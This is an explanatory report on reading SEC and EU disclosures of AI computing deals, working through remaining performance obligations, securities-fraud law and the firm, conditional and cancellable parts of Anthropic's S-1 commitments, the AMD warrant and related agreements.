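Sellers report remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue they have not yet earned. Under US accounting rules, a company can count a contract only if both sides have approved it and are committed to it, the payment terms are clear, and the customer will probably pay. A letter of intent does not meet these conditions. The company can count revenue only for the period in which both sides have enforceable obligations. Suppose a customer signs for five years at $2 billion a year but can leave after the second year without a substantial penalty. The headline sum is $10 billion, but the seller should report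 $4 billion. Sellers can leave out contracts of a year or less and some payments that depend on usage, so the figure can understate likely sales.

"Backlog" often means remaining performance obligations, but no accounting rule defines it, and some companies use a wider measure. CoreWeave reported a "revenue backlog" of $25.9 billion at the end of March 2025, of which $14.7 billion was remaining performance obligations. The other $11.2 billion was revenue that CoreWeave expected under committed contracts but that did not yet meet the accounting definition. A reader comparing two companies should check that both use the same measure, though the difference in definition does not make the $11.2 billion doubtful.

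Remaining performance obligations also include revenue the seller may fail to earn. If CoreWeave cannot get a data center running, it may never earn that data center's revenue, even if the customer has firmly promised to pay.

Disclosures of buyers' obligations are more scattered. A purchase obligation is future spending that a buyer has committed to by contract. Companies must disclose certain long-term purchase obligations that they cannot easily cancel in the notes to their accounts, and many disclose more than that. Nvidia, for example, reported about $50 billion in outstanding supply commitments, mostly to manufacturers, in the same quarterly report that described its "opportunity to invest" in OpenAI. It gave no comparable figure for the OpenAI plan.

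Leases are a separate category, and for data centers they can be the largest. Once a lease has begun, the tenant records the future payments as a debt on its balance sheet. A lease the tenant has signed but that has not begun appears only in a note to the financial statements. At the end of November 2025, Oracle had $248 billion in such lease commitments, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years.

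Item 303 of Regulation S-K, which governs management's discussion of the results, brings these obligations together. A company must describe its material cash requirements, including commitments for capital spending, and say where it expects to get the money. It must also specify the type of obligation and the period over which it will pay. Until 2021, most companies had to list these obligations in a table, with a separate row for purchase obligations, which the SEC defined as enforceable agreements that fixed the quantity, price and timing. The SEC then abolished the table to avoid repetition. Companies still disclose most of the content, but comparing two companies now takes longer.

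In this discussion, companies often describe what they expect to spend right next to what they have contracted to spend, and only the contracted spending binds them. A planned $50 billion of capital spending does not become a purchase obligation because it appears there.

Unlike press releases, quarterly and annual reports also require the chief executive and the finance chief to each certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and does not mislead by omission. This may partly explain why Nvidia described the OpenAI plan much more carefully in its quarterly report than on the day it announced it.

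### When a misleading announcement breaks the law

Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling a security. It also forbids half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out a material fact. Whoever brings the case must show that the speaker meant to deceive, though most courts also accept recklessness. Investors who sue must also show that the statement caused their loss.

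SEC Rule 10b-5(b) does not punish silence by itself. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court compared silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. A company can keep quiet about a letter of intent if no other rule requires it to speak. Once the company announces "a $20 billion partnership", omitting that neither side has to go through with the deal could be a half-truth, depending on what else the announcement includes.

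In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court addressed how likely a deal must be before it is material. Basic, which made materials for the steel industry, had been discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering since 1976 and publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks. In December 1978, its board approved an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold for less after the denials sued. Basic argued that merger talks could not be material until the companies had agreed on price and structure, an approach some lower courts had adopted.

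The Court rejected that rule. It held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude, weighed against the company's whole business. Evidence of probability includes board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations. Take a company worth $50 billion, with two pieces of news:

- It has signed a letter of intent for a deal that would add $10 billion to its value, with a 30% chance of completion. The expected gain is 0.3 × $10 billion = $3 billion, or 6% of the company.
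- It has signed a contract that will almost certainly add $100 million. That is 0.2% of the company.

The non-binding letter of intent is probably material, and the binding contract probably is not. The Court did not set a percentage at which an event becomes material, and judges do not usually multiply probability by magnitude, but the example shows that "material" does not mean "binding". Item 1.01 requires a report only when an agreement is both. A company with the letter of intent would therefore owe no report under that item, but it could not lawfully deny that the talks existed. It could decline to comment, which the Court treated as equivalent to silence.

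The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives legal protection to labeled forecasts. Even if a company gave no proper warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The Act counts management's "plans and objectives" as forward-looking statements, so Nvidia's stated intention to invest up to $100 billion would probably qualify. A statement such as "We have signed a contract" would not qualify, because it describes a past event.

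This safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, not to cases the SEC brings. It covers only companies that already file reports with the SEC, so OpenAI could not have relied on it in 2025. It also excludes initial public offerings, when many investors first buy into a young company. A company going public can still point to its warnings under an older, judge-made doctrine, but that protection is less certain.

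Liability for a prospectus is also stricter. To sell shares to the public, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which consists mainly of the prospectus it gives investors. If the registration statement contains a material error, or omits a material fact that the rules required, buyers can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act without showing that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defense. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated properly, which gives them a strong reason to ask for the signed contract supporting each large number. If an investor paid $50 a share in the offering and still held the shares when the suit began, at a price of $35, damages would start at $15 a share, less whatever part of the fall the company can show had another cause.

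When a company files a Form S-1 as its first registration statement, it must include material contracts outside the ordinary course of business that it signed in the previous two years or has yet to perform. If the company was private until then, this may be the first time outsiders can compare its past announcements with the contracts it signed.

### SEC cases over false claims about AI

The SEC has brought several cases over false claims about AI. The first two, in March 2024, were against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, which agreed to pay $400,000 in total, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

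| Who | What they told investors or clients | What the SEC found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | It used clients' data in AI models that chose investments | It had not built that capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its own AI took drive-through orders without human help | Another firm's technology ran the early systems; in Presto's own version, people had to help with most orders | Order to stop violating the law, no fine |
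| Founder of Nate, 2025 | The company's shopping app completed purchases with AI | Contractors completed them by hand, while the company raised over $42 million | SEC lawsuit seeking penalties, repayment and a ban on running public companies; separate criminal charges |

Nate was a private company, unlike Presto, which was listed. Rule 10b-5 covers the sale of any security, so a startup that lies to its venture investors can break the rule even if it never files a form. In the other three cases, the SEC did not have to prove intent to deceive, because some of the laws it enforces also cover careless misstatements.

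The AI cases reported in 2026 included cruder frauds. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) described a suit against two shell companies that the SEC accuses of posing as advisers from well-known financial firms in WhatsApp groups. They allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people for a crypto platform with AI trading signals that did not exist. *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) put losses from fake AI trading schemes at more than $15 million, which may include the same victims' losses.

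All these defendants made, or allegedly made, claims that were untrue when they made them. Investigators could check what Presto's software did in 2022 or who was completing Nate's purchases. By contrast, a company that says it intends to build ten data centers, and does intend to, has made a true statement even if it later builds only four. An announcement like this could be fraudulent if executives had already decided to build only four, or if they told investors that the money was in place when they knew a lender had turned them down. But investigators would need evidence of what the executives knew, such as emails or board papers, because a missed target alone doesn't show it.

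None of these cases concerned an announced computing deal, but the SEC may be looking at the subject. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures and was mainly concerned with whether material information was accurate. EconoTimes notes that Reuters mentioned investors' worries about circular deals but did not identify any company or transaction under review. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* described two targets, people who use AI to deceive others on social media and companies that do not properly disclose how they use AI. A non-binding deal presented as a firm one fits neither description neatly, although Rule 10b-5 could apply to it.

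### What the rules leave out

The largest gap in disclosure is private companies, which generally file none of these reports until they sell shares to the public or acquire enough shareholders to trigger registration. OpenAI was private throughout the deals described in the previous section, so outsiders learned about its obligations mainly from its partners' filings. If both parties to a deal are private, there may be no filing that describes it.

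Other deals go undisclosed because they are small relative to the company. A $21 billion order is very large for CoreWeave but equals only 3.5% of what Meta said it would spend in the United States by 2028, so Meta could reasonably decide that no single supplier's contract is material to it. Companies first make that judgment themselves, usually with their lawyers, and outsiders see the result without the reasoning.

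Foreign companies with US listings often follow lighter rules. Many report news on Form 6-K, which has no equivalent of Item 1.01 and mostly contains what the company has published at home. Because of these lighter rules, the ordinary-course exemption and the redactions, the lack of a filing is weak evidence that a deal is non-binding. It is stronger evidence when the deal would transform a small, public US company, because it is hard to think of a lawful reason for such a company not to report a signed contract of that size.

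### The European rule

The European Union imposes a broader duty. Under its Market Abuse Regulation, a company that has had its shares admitted to trading on an EU market must publish as soon as possible any inside information that directly concerns it. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to significantly affect the share price. The regulation has no exemption for ordinary business and no list of triggering events, so it covers even a routine sale if the sale is large enough to move the price.

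Both EU and American tests can cover a deal that is still uncertain, but they differ. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), a case about how soon the carmaker should have announced its chief executive's departure, the EU's Court of Justice held that a future event must have a realistic prospect of happening to be inside information, even if it would have a large effect on the share price. A deal with a 5% chance of doubling a company's value might well be material under *Basic*. In the EU it probably would not yet be inside information, although a step already taken toward it might be.

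Since June 5, 2026, under an amendment in a package called the Listing Act, a company has had to publish only the final event of a drawn-out process, not the intermediate steps. Suppose a company starts serious talks in January, signs a memorandum of understanding in March and signs the definitive agreement in July. Under the old rule, it had to publish the talks and the memorandum if they were inside information, unless it met the conditions for a delay. Now it has to publish only the agreement, but it must keep the earlier steps confidential and publish if they leak. The ban on insider trading still applies throughout, so an executive who knows about the memorandum in March cannot buy shares based on it.

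The amendment brings Europe closer to American practice for memoranda and letters of intent. EU companies will probably make fewer early announcements solely to comply with the law. When one does announce a memorandum, it is now more likely to have done so by choice, so the announcement is slightly weaker evidence of how important its lawyers thought the deal was.

### Proposed changes in the United States

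On May 5, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to let public companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. A company that chose this would file one report on a new Form 10-S and one annual report. It would make the choice each year by ticking a box on its annual report or a registration statement, according to Orrick's *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies* (2026). Cohen, Downes and colleagues (2026) explain in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* that the new form would contain the same kinds of information as a quarterly report but cover six months.

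The main drawback for anyone tracking AI deals would be delay. A company that signs a material contract in January now files it with its report for the quarter ending in March. Under the proposal, it could wait for the report covering the six months to June. Companies would also report purchase obligations and remaining performance obligations half as often. Form 8-K would matter more because it would often be the only required report for months.

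The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute, which represent or certify financial professionals, warned that moving from quarterly to semiannual reporting would widen information gaps between investors (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). Schrand, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* that the SEC overstates the benefits of the change and understates its harms. They still described it as a proposal on November 24, 2026, so the quarterly requirement remained in force.

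Other changes could follow. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, has ordered a review of all of Regulation S-K, which contains both the exhibit rule and Item 303. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he complained that companies now bury investors in immaterial information. That fairly describes many annual reports, but the details that help an observer judge one contract are often ones a typical investor would skip. The SEC's November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would amend Item 601, but it concerns executives' pay, not supply deals. The existing requirements apply in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

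### A short search routine

EDGAR, the SEC's public database, is free and holds all the US filings described here. Checking one announcement usually takes less than an hour.

1. Look up each party by its legal name. If only one is public, start there. If neither is, search for a public lender, landlord or chip supplier to the project.
2. List the company's 8-Ks from a few days before the announcement to a week after it, and note the item numbers. Item 1.01 points to a contract. Items 7.01 and 8.01 leave the question open.
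3. Open the exhibits. Numbers beginning with 10 are material contracts, while 99.1 is often just the press release. In a contract, check the first page for a notice of redactions, then look for the sections on termination, conditions and governing law.
4. Open the next quarterly or annual report and read its exhibit index, since companies often file the contract there. Then search the report for "remaining performance obligations", "purchase", "not yet commenced" and the other party's name.
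5. Use EDGAR's full-text search, which covers filings since 2001, to look for the other party's name in everybody's filings. A supplier or lender may describe the deal more precisely than either company in the headline.
6. Look for later 8-Ks under Item 1.02, and for amendments to the contract, which can shrink a deal without ending it.
7. If the contract has many redactions, look for letters between the company and the SEC's staff, under the form types UPLOAD and CORRESP. The SEC publishes them at least 20 business days after it finishes a review.

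If the search finds nothing, the reader can note the date and which of the gaps might explain it, then repeat step 4 when the next report comes out.

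## Splitting a headline sum into owed, conditional and cancellable parts

A reader who has found a contract, or a filing that describes one, can start to work out how much anyone owes under it. A headline sum often combines payments a company must make, payments that depend on a later event, and payments it can cancel. It may also include purchases that nobody has promised to make.

### The terms that shrink a headline

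Suppose an AI company announces that it will rent computing capacity "worth up to $12 billion" over six years. The contract, an invented one, has these terms:

- A take-or-pay minimum of $1.5 billion a year, which the company must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Over six years that comes to $9 billion. The other $3 billion is only an option to rent more.
- A condition. A third of the capacity will stand in a building that still needs a permit, and the company pays for that third only if the permit arrives.
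- A termination right. The company can leave after four years for a fee of $500 million.

If the company leaves early, it avoids $3 billion in minimum payments for the last two years but pays the $500 million fee, so $2.5 billion of the headline sum is cancellable. The minimum for the first four years is $6 billion, of which $2 billion depends on the permit. The company therefore owes the other $4 billion plus the fee, or $4.5 billion, which is 37.5% of the headline sum.

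Even that $4.5 billion usually falls due only as the supplier delivers. If the data center opens a year late, the payments will probably start a year late too, and the customer may have the right to cancel whatever has not been delivered.

Money counts as cancellable if the customer can leave even when the supplier is meeting its obligations. A right to leave for cause is not enough, because nearly every contract contains one.

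### Anthropic's $895.4 billion

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before its initial public offering. It left the total of its spending commitments blank, then added the figure in an amendment dated November 2. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports the total as about $895.4 billion. It covers purchase commitments and leases signed before and after September 30, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure.

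The amendment also shows how much of the total is conditional or can be cancelled. About $213.8 billion relates to arrangements with "exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement" (quoted in *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic expected to pay about $69.8 billion of the total in the twelve months after September 30, including $4.3 billion from this group. Subtracting the $213.8 billion from the total gives the amount outside this group, of which Anthropic expected to pay about $65.5 billion in those twelve months.

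| Billions of dollars | Due by Sept. 30, 2027 | Due later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional or terminable | 4.3 | 209.5 | 213.8 |
| Neither | 65.5 | 616.1 | 681.6 |
| Total | 69.8 | 825.6 | 895.4 |

The conditional or terminable group makes up 24% of the total (213.8 ÷ 895.4), but only 6% of what falls due in the first year (4.3 ÷ 69.8). This is expected, because later payments are often for buildings that nobody has finished or even financed. The first-year figure is therefore a much better guide to what Anthropic will end up paying than the total, which is a fairly poor one.

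Payment of the $681.6 billion is also uncertain, because suppliers still have to deliver and Anthropic has to have the money. At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owed over the following year. Its customers have committed to much less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations in June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay if demand fell short.

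A further amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the first year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later. Anyone quoting a figure from a registration statement should give the date of the version it came from.

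### What Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Of the large parts of the $895.4 billion, the firmest is the minimum that Anthropic promised to spend with three cloud companies. Sean (2026) describes the terms in the November 2 amendment and calculates the yearly averages in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
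|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Serious breach by Microsoft, or block by block for capacity it has not delivered |

The three minimums, all take-or-pay, add up to $276.2 billion, or 31% of everything Anthropic has signed for. The Google and Amazon contracts enforce them with a "true-up", a payment that covers any shortfall. If Anthropic had bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe Amazon another $20 billion and get nothing in return. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the true-ups are subject to some adjustments and exceptions, so Anthropic could owe somewhat less.

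Even with a minimum in the contract, what Anthropic owes Microsoft depends on delivery. If Microsoft failed to supply a block of capacity worth $5 billion, Anthropic could cancel that block, which would presumably reduce what it owes to about $39.9 billion. Sean points out that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. It is unclear whether any of that capacity was meant for Anthropic.

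A take-or-pay contract can also cost more than its stated minimum. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes how some of Anthropic's power and data-center arrangements run for 20 years, with prices that rise every year. They also pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap, so a sharp rise in the price of natural gas would add to what Anthropic owes even if it used no more computing. Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom last only five years, so it will have to keep paying for some of this power long after it has replaced the chips.

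### The Nscale and Lambda conditions

Nscale and Lambda, smaller companies that rent out computing capacity, both need outside help to build what they have promised Anthropic. Nscale has to make its "best efforts" to obtain financing, so it would not necessarily break the contract if every lender turned it down. The technology analyst Patience put the amount that depends on this financing at up to $44.6 billion, and wrote on November 19 that Nscale had not yet found the money.

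According to Cape Fear Advisors, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. Patience wrote that Lambda had already missed a lease deadline and that Anthropic may now terminate the contract. This rests on one analyst's reading, but it is worth checking in any contract whether a missed condition ends the commitment automatically or only gives one party the right to end it. An automatic end would leave neither side a choice, while a right to terminate would let Anthropic wait, ask for a lower price, or let Lambda continue.

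Both amounts probably belong in the $213.8 billion group, where they would account for $79.5 billion, or 37%. Other arrangements are also conditional. A deal with AMD depends on agreeing "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms", which leaves so many terms open that the deal resembles the preliminary agreements that courts have struggled with. Some data-center leases depend on the landlord getting a loan or permits.

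Financing conditions are somewhat circular. A lender looks at Anthropic's promise to pay before financing a data center, but that promise takes effect only once the supplier has the loan. This works while lenders are willing to lend, but in November 2026 they were wary. Patience noted that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15%, a rate investors demand when they see a serious risk of not being repaid. Nscale's borrowing is therefore a better guide than Anthropic's announcements to whether the $44.6 billion will ever come due.

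### Where the SpaceX agreements fit

Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceX under two agreements, but either company can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Anthropic appears to have left out at least part of this spending from the $213.8 billion group. Once SpaceX has delivered everything, the capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month. That would come to about $9.3 billion for July to September 2027, when Anthropic could already have left both agreements, but the whole group contains only $4.3 billion due by the end of that September.

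The word "exercisable" probably explains this, because the termination rights existed on November 2 but neither company could yet give notice. Anthropic may have counted the full $120.5 billion as firm, or only the months it cannot cancel. The totals alone are not enough to tell which. If it counted the full amount as firm, reclassifying that amount would raise the conditional or terminable share from 24% to about 37% (334.3 ÷ 895.4). That is an upper limit, because Anthropic must pay for the first several months.

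### Why the press totals differ

At least six totals for Anthropic's commitments appeared in the news in late 2026, most of them from the same filing. Kahn gave two, $475 billion and $750 billion. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave another, as did Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) used a running ledger of contracts.

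| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Purchases of cloud computing, including SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
| $517 billion | The Information | Computing deals over 11 months |
| $542 to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of commitments, plus an estimate for chips to come in 2028 to 2031 |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire | Signed computing contracts at face value, including maximums but not data-center leases |
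| $750 billion | Kahn | The $475 billion plus leases of chips |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, November 2 | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 |

Leases account for most of the difference between the bottom and the top of the table. By November 10, Anthropic estimated that it would pay $451.2 billion, about half of its total, on leases it had signed but that had not started by the end of September. AIStockWire keeps data-center leases in a separate table because tenants often resell leased space as cloud computing, so adding leases and cloud computing together could count the same money twice.

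The totals also differ in how they count maximums. Kahn wrote that Anthropic had pledged "at least $389.9 billion" to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That figure adds SpaceX's $120.5 billion to the three cloud minimums as they stood in October (110.0 + 114.5 + 44.9 = 269.4). But $120.5 billion is the most Anthropic would pay SpaceX, and Anthropic can leave the deal long before paying that much. So "at least" should have applied only to the $269.4 billion and whatever Anthropic cannot avoid paying SpaceX.

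Another difference comes from an estimate that Anthropic left out of its table of obligations. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 for capacity based on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The amount will depend on prices, how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic uses it. Forlini adds this estimate to $417 billion to get a range of $542 billion to $567 billion. Forlini also describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on December 31, 2025, which is hard to reconcile with other readings of the filing. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had $54.6 billion in purchase commitments and $50.2 billion in leases not yet started at that date.

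Adding up the components in the filing doesn't fix such problems, because the components overlap. Global Data Center Hub found $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases not yet started at the end of June, and about $245 billion from agreements signed or amended after June. The total of about $832 billion means little, since an amended contract, for example, could appear both in the June figures and among the later amendments.

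Zinner was more cautious about a similar discrepancy. An earlier news report had put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years, while the October filing gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years. Zinner sensibly declined to say that the filing corrected the report, because the two figures might cover different agreements. The next amendment raised the minimum by $6.8 billion.

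The best total depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much cash Anthropic needs soon should use the $69.8 billion. Someone estimating what it would still owe if demand for its models collapsed could start from the $681.6 billion and subtract the SpaceX payments it can avoid. The $895.4 billion is a reasonable measure of how much capacity Anthropic was trying to secure, but it should not be described as the amount Anthropic owes.

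### Investments that arrive in tranches

Investment announcements need the same treatment, since investors often pay in tranches, or instalments that depend on milestones. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon would invest $5 billion and might add $20 billion over time. Google's headline figures that month were $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion later. The two headline sums totalled $65 billion, of which only $15 billion (23%) was immediate.

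According to the October registration statement, Google had bought about $10.0 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March, and Amazon about $5.0 billion under one signed in April. Zinner puts the further financing still on offer at up to $20 billion from Google and up to $15 billion from Amazon, which is $10 billion and $5 billion less, respectively, than the April headline figures. Those figures were out of date within six months, perhaps because the two companies had paid some of the conditional money or because the parties had changed the terms.

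Anthropic can ask for Google's money until December 2030. It must first reach revenue targets, measured over the preceding twelve months, and satisfy conditions under certain computing contracts with other companies. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past, but Google can defer the funding that depends on them. Google also had an option to buy shares alongside the IPO, and using it would reduce the remaining financing by up to $10 billion, so as little as $10 billion of the original $30 billion might still be available.

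Amazon's $15 billion comes in three installments of $5 billion, each released when computing capacity under the companies' commercial agreements reaches a milestone. So the money becomes available as Anthropic takes on more of Amazon's capacity, which Anthropic has to pay for. Even if Amazon invests all $15 billion on top of its first $5 billion, the total covers only 18% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon.

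These tranches are much firmer than Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI, because Google and Amazon have signed contracts that oblige them to provide money if Anthropic meets the conditions. But outsiders cannot measure how close Anthropic is. The revenue targets behind Google's money and the capacity milestones behind Amazon's are among the terms blacked out in the published contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

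A conditional investment may also arrive as a loan. Amazon's agreement normally limits its stake in Anthropic to 12%, and Google's limits its stake to 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own limit. Any financing that would take an investor above its limit stays as interest-free debt, which Anthropic may eventually have to repay. Amazon already holds $6.2 billion of older loans that could not convert into shares because of its limit.

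Broadcom's financing is the least like an ordinary investment. Broadcom has committed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, from Anthropic. The notes can cover only the rent on chips that Broadcom leases to an Anthropic subsidiary, and Broadcom provides no cash. They normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. A headline can accurately call this $42 billion of financing for Anthropic, but adding that sum to Anthropic's cash would overstate what the company can spend on anything else.

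Some conditions resolve quickly. In early November, seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares if its IPO went ahead (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement*, 2026). On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that both the IPO and the private sale had closed. For the nine or ten days in between, the $26 billion was conditional, but an observer would have been right to expect the sale to close.

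### The AMD warrant

In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, announced that OpenAI would deploy six gigawatts of its processors. To encourage the purchases, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers up to 160 million shares, roughly a tenth of the company, at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total.

OpenAI cannot use the warrant until it vests, and it vests in tranches. AMD's announcement and its filing with the SEC set three requirements:

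1. Purchases. The first tranche vests with the first gigawatt, and later ones as OpenAI's purchases, direct or through other companies, grow to six gigawatts.
2. AMD's share price. It must reach targets that rise with each stage, up to $600 for the last tranche.
3. Technical and commercial milestones that OpenAI has to meet.

A tranche vests only if all three conditions are met. If OpenAI bought all six gigawatts but AMD's shares never reached $600, the last tranche would not vest. If the share price rose sharply but OpenAI bought nothing, OpenAI would get no shares. The warrant expires in October 2030, so OpenAI could also lose some of the stock if data center construction were delayed for long.

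The warrant works much like a discount that AMD pays in shares. As an invented example, suppose 20 million shares vest when AMD trades at $250, after OpenAI has bought $25 billion of chips. Those shares would be worth $5 billion, or 20% of the purchase price. A seller's revenue from such a deal therefore overstates what the seller gains. The cost falls on AMD's existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company.

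The full 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion at the final target of $600, and were worth about $26 billion at the price of about $165 just before the announcement. OpenAI owned none of them that day. Nothing vested in 2025, because the first gigawatt was not due to start until the second half of 2026, with chips that AMD had not yet begun shipping. Starting to deploy a gigawatt is also different from finishing one. Until AMD reports that a tranche has vested, an observer should count OpenAI's stake under the warrant as zero. The natural place to check is AMD's annual report for 2026, due early in 2027.

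The warrant also does not oblige OpenAI to buy anything, though it rewards purchases with shares that could be worth tens of billions of dollars, which is a strong reason to make them. If OpenAI bought from someone else, under the warrant it would lose only the unvested shares. Any duty to buy has to come from the supply contract, which a reader can check for a take-or-pay minimum.

### Guarantees and the Ohio campus

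A guarantee is a promise to pay if something goes wrong, usually if another company fails to pay. Anthropic, for example, has guaranteed a US data-center operator's contract to buy electricity, for up to $500 million. The guarantee is binding, but Anthropic will pay nothing if the operator pays its own bills, so the $500 million belongs in a separate column from a take-or-pay minimum.

Press reports in July 2026 put Nvidia's guarantee for a data-center campus in Ohio, planned for OpenAI, at up to $250 billion. The guarantee Nvidia signed in August had a cap of $105 billion. A reader who relied on the July figure would have overstated Nvidia's maximum exposure by $145 billion.

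The type of guarantee, as well as the cap, changes the meaning of the headline. Nvidia guaranteed the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent. Under a rent guarantee, if OpenAI stopped paying and the landlord lost $8 billion of rent, Nvidia would owe that $8 billion. Under a guarantee of value, the guarantor typically pays only if the property is worth less than an agreed amount. If that amount were $100 billion and the buildings were worth $70 billion, Nvidia would owe $30 billion. If OpenAI left but another tenant wanted the campus and the buildings held their value, Nvidia would owe nothing.

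This makes the guarantee less generous to OpenAI than "Nvidia backs OpenAI's lease" suggests, but it still gives lenders a good deal of protection. They worry less about a tenant leaving if they know somebody will cover a fall in the property's value.

Nvidia's losses would tend to come at the same time. OpenAI is most likely to abandon a campus when demand for AI computing has fallen, which is also when an empty data center would be hardest to rent or sell. Nvidia's chip sales would probably be falling then too. The $105 billion is a maximum, and the expected cost is surely far lower, but multiplying that maximum by the chance that OpenAI fails in ordinary times would understate the risk.

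## Comparing what the two parties to a deal have filed

Two companies that sign a contract often describe it differently because they write for different investors, at different times and under different rules. A reader can usually learn more about what each company owes by comparing the two descriptions than by reading either one alone.

The reader first finds every party to the deal that files accounts. Besides the buyer and seller, a landlord, lender, chip supplier or guarantor may have described the deal. The reader then copies out each description with its date and compares the price, the quantity, the start and end dates, and the earliest date either side can leave. Sellers also disclose customer concentration, the share of their revenue that comes from any customer who accounts for more than a tenth of it. They often withhold the customer's name, but the reader can use the percentage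 to estimate what that customer actually paid.

When two descriptions disagree, the parties may have changed the contract in between, so the dates are the first thing to check. Accounting can also explain the difference, since a customer might correctly report the most it could spend while the seller correctly includes only the part the customer cannot cancel in its remaining performance obligations. A misleading claim is harder to establish, but it becomes plausible when two statements about the same agreement, on the same date and using the same measure, cannot both be true.

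### The Anthropic and SpaceX agreements

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026, along with its Colossus data centers. On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would use "all of the compute capacity at their Colossus 1 data center", with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of the two companies' filings points out that Anthropic didn't give the price, the length or the terms for ending the deal.

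SpaceX, the seller, disclosed the price two weeks later because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It wrote in its registration statement of May 20 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the passage the same day, including its final sentence: "The agreements may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice." Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) mentioned the right to terminate in the article but not in the headline.

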